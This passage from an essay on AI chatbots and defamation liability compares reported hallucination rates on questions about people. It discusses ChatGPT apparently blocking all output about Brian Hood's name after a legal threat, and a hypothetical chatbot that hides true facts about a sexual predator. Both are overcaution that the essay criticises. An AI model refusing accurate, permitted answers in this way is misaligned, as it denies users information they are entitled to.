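OpenAI has used a test called PersonQA, which asks for facts about people. Techzine reports that GPT-4.5 had a hallucination rate of 19 percent on the test, citing the system card, a safety report that OpenAI published with the model in February 2025. That is 190 times the rate in the example, but the two rates measure different things, because PersonQA counts errors that seldom harm anyone, such as a wrong birthplace.

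More recent cards show large improvements in general accuracy. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60 percent fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on three sets of difficult prompts, which came from conversations full of factual questions, chats in which users had reported an error, and the fields of medicine, law and finance. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published a month later, again reports substantially fewer errors on the chats with user-reported errors. Neither card's section on hallucinations gives a separate rate for questions about people.

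User reports are a poor way to find false accusations. An employer who believes a chatbot's false claim that an applicant went to prison will not report it, so the most harmful falsehoods are the least likely to enter the test. OpenAI also removes identifying details from these conversations. If that includes the names of the people discussed, the test can't show whether the model would accuse them again.

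Newer models do not always guess less. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.1 declined fewer factual questions than Mythos 5 when it had to rely on memory. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its overall score fell slightly. A test that counted only right answers would have shown an improvement.

These results suggest that commercial pressure reduces errors in general, even though no American court appears to have made a company pay damages for a defamatory one. They do not show whether it reduces the kind of error that someone would sue for defamation over. A developer could test this by asking models about a large sample of private people, with their consent, and publishing how often each model falsely accuses someone of a crime.

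### Names that ChatGPT would not discuss

A filter is the clearest change that a legal threat seems to have produced. After Brian Hood, the Australian mayor, threatened to sue, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT's false claim that he had been convicted of bribery, according to press reports that Musser and colleagues cite. By December 2024, ChatGPT was stopping when it reached his name, and the clinic's brief mentions several other people whose names OpenAI appeared to have filtered. OpenAI may have blocked only the claim about Hood at first and his name later, or the reports may describe the same filter differently.

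If developers blocked only the false claim that Brian Hood was convicted, ChatGPT could still explain that he had helped expose the bribery. Blocking his name hides that too, and it affects everyone else called Brian Hood. An employer who finds that a chatbot will discuss every applicant except one might well wonder what that person did.

Volokh's table of known falsehoods would avoid most of this if the filter worked well, because it targets a specific assertion about a person. But blocking a name is easier and more reliable, and the company has little legal reason to do more. A chatbot can't defame Hood by describing him accurately or by saying nothing about him, so under all six rules the company owes him nothing in either case, and only its customers have a reason to prefer the accurate answer.

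Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley expect broad liability to produce systems that say only nice things about people, or nothing at all. Their example is a chatbot that conceals true information about a sexual predator. Such a chatbot would score well on a measure that counted only defamatory statements. A fair measure of truthfulness would also penalize it for withholding accurate answers, and would score "I found no reliable record of a conviction" higher than a refusal to discuss the person.

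Hood's case is one example, and nobody knows whether OpenAI would have blocked the claim if he had emailed without threatening to sue. Italy's 2023 order that OpenAI let people correct or erase false information about themselves is better evidence that regulation can change a product, but it does not show that the number of false answers fell. Volokh, the clinic, Calvert, and Henderson and his co-authors all base their predictions on reasoning about incentives. No study appears to have measured whether liability changes how often a developer's models make false statements about people.

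Comparing Germany with the United States could test this. Since the Munich and Aachen rulings, Google has had more reason to worry about false summaries in Germany than in most American states. A researcher could repeatedly run the same searches about private individuals and small businesses from both countries over several months, and count how often Google shows a false accusation, an accurate summary or no summary.
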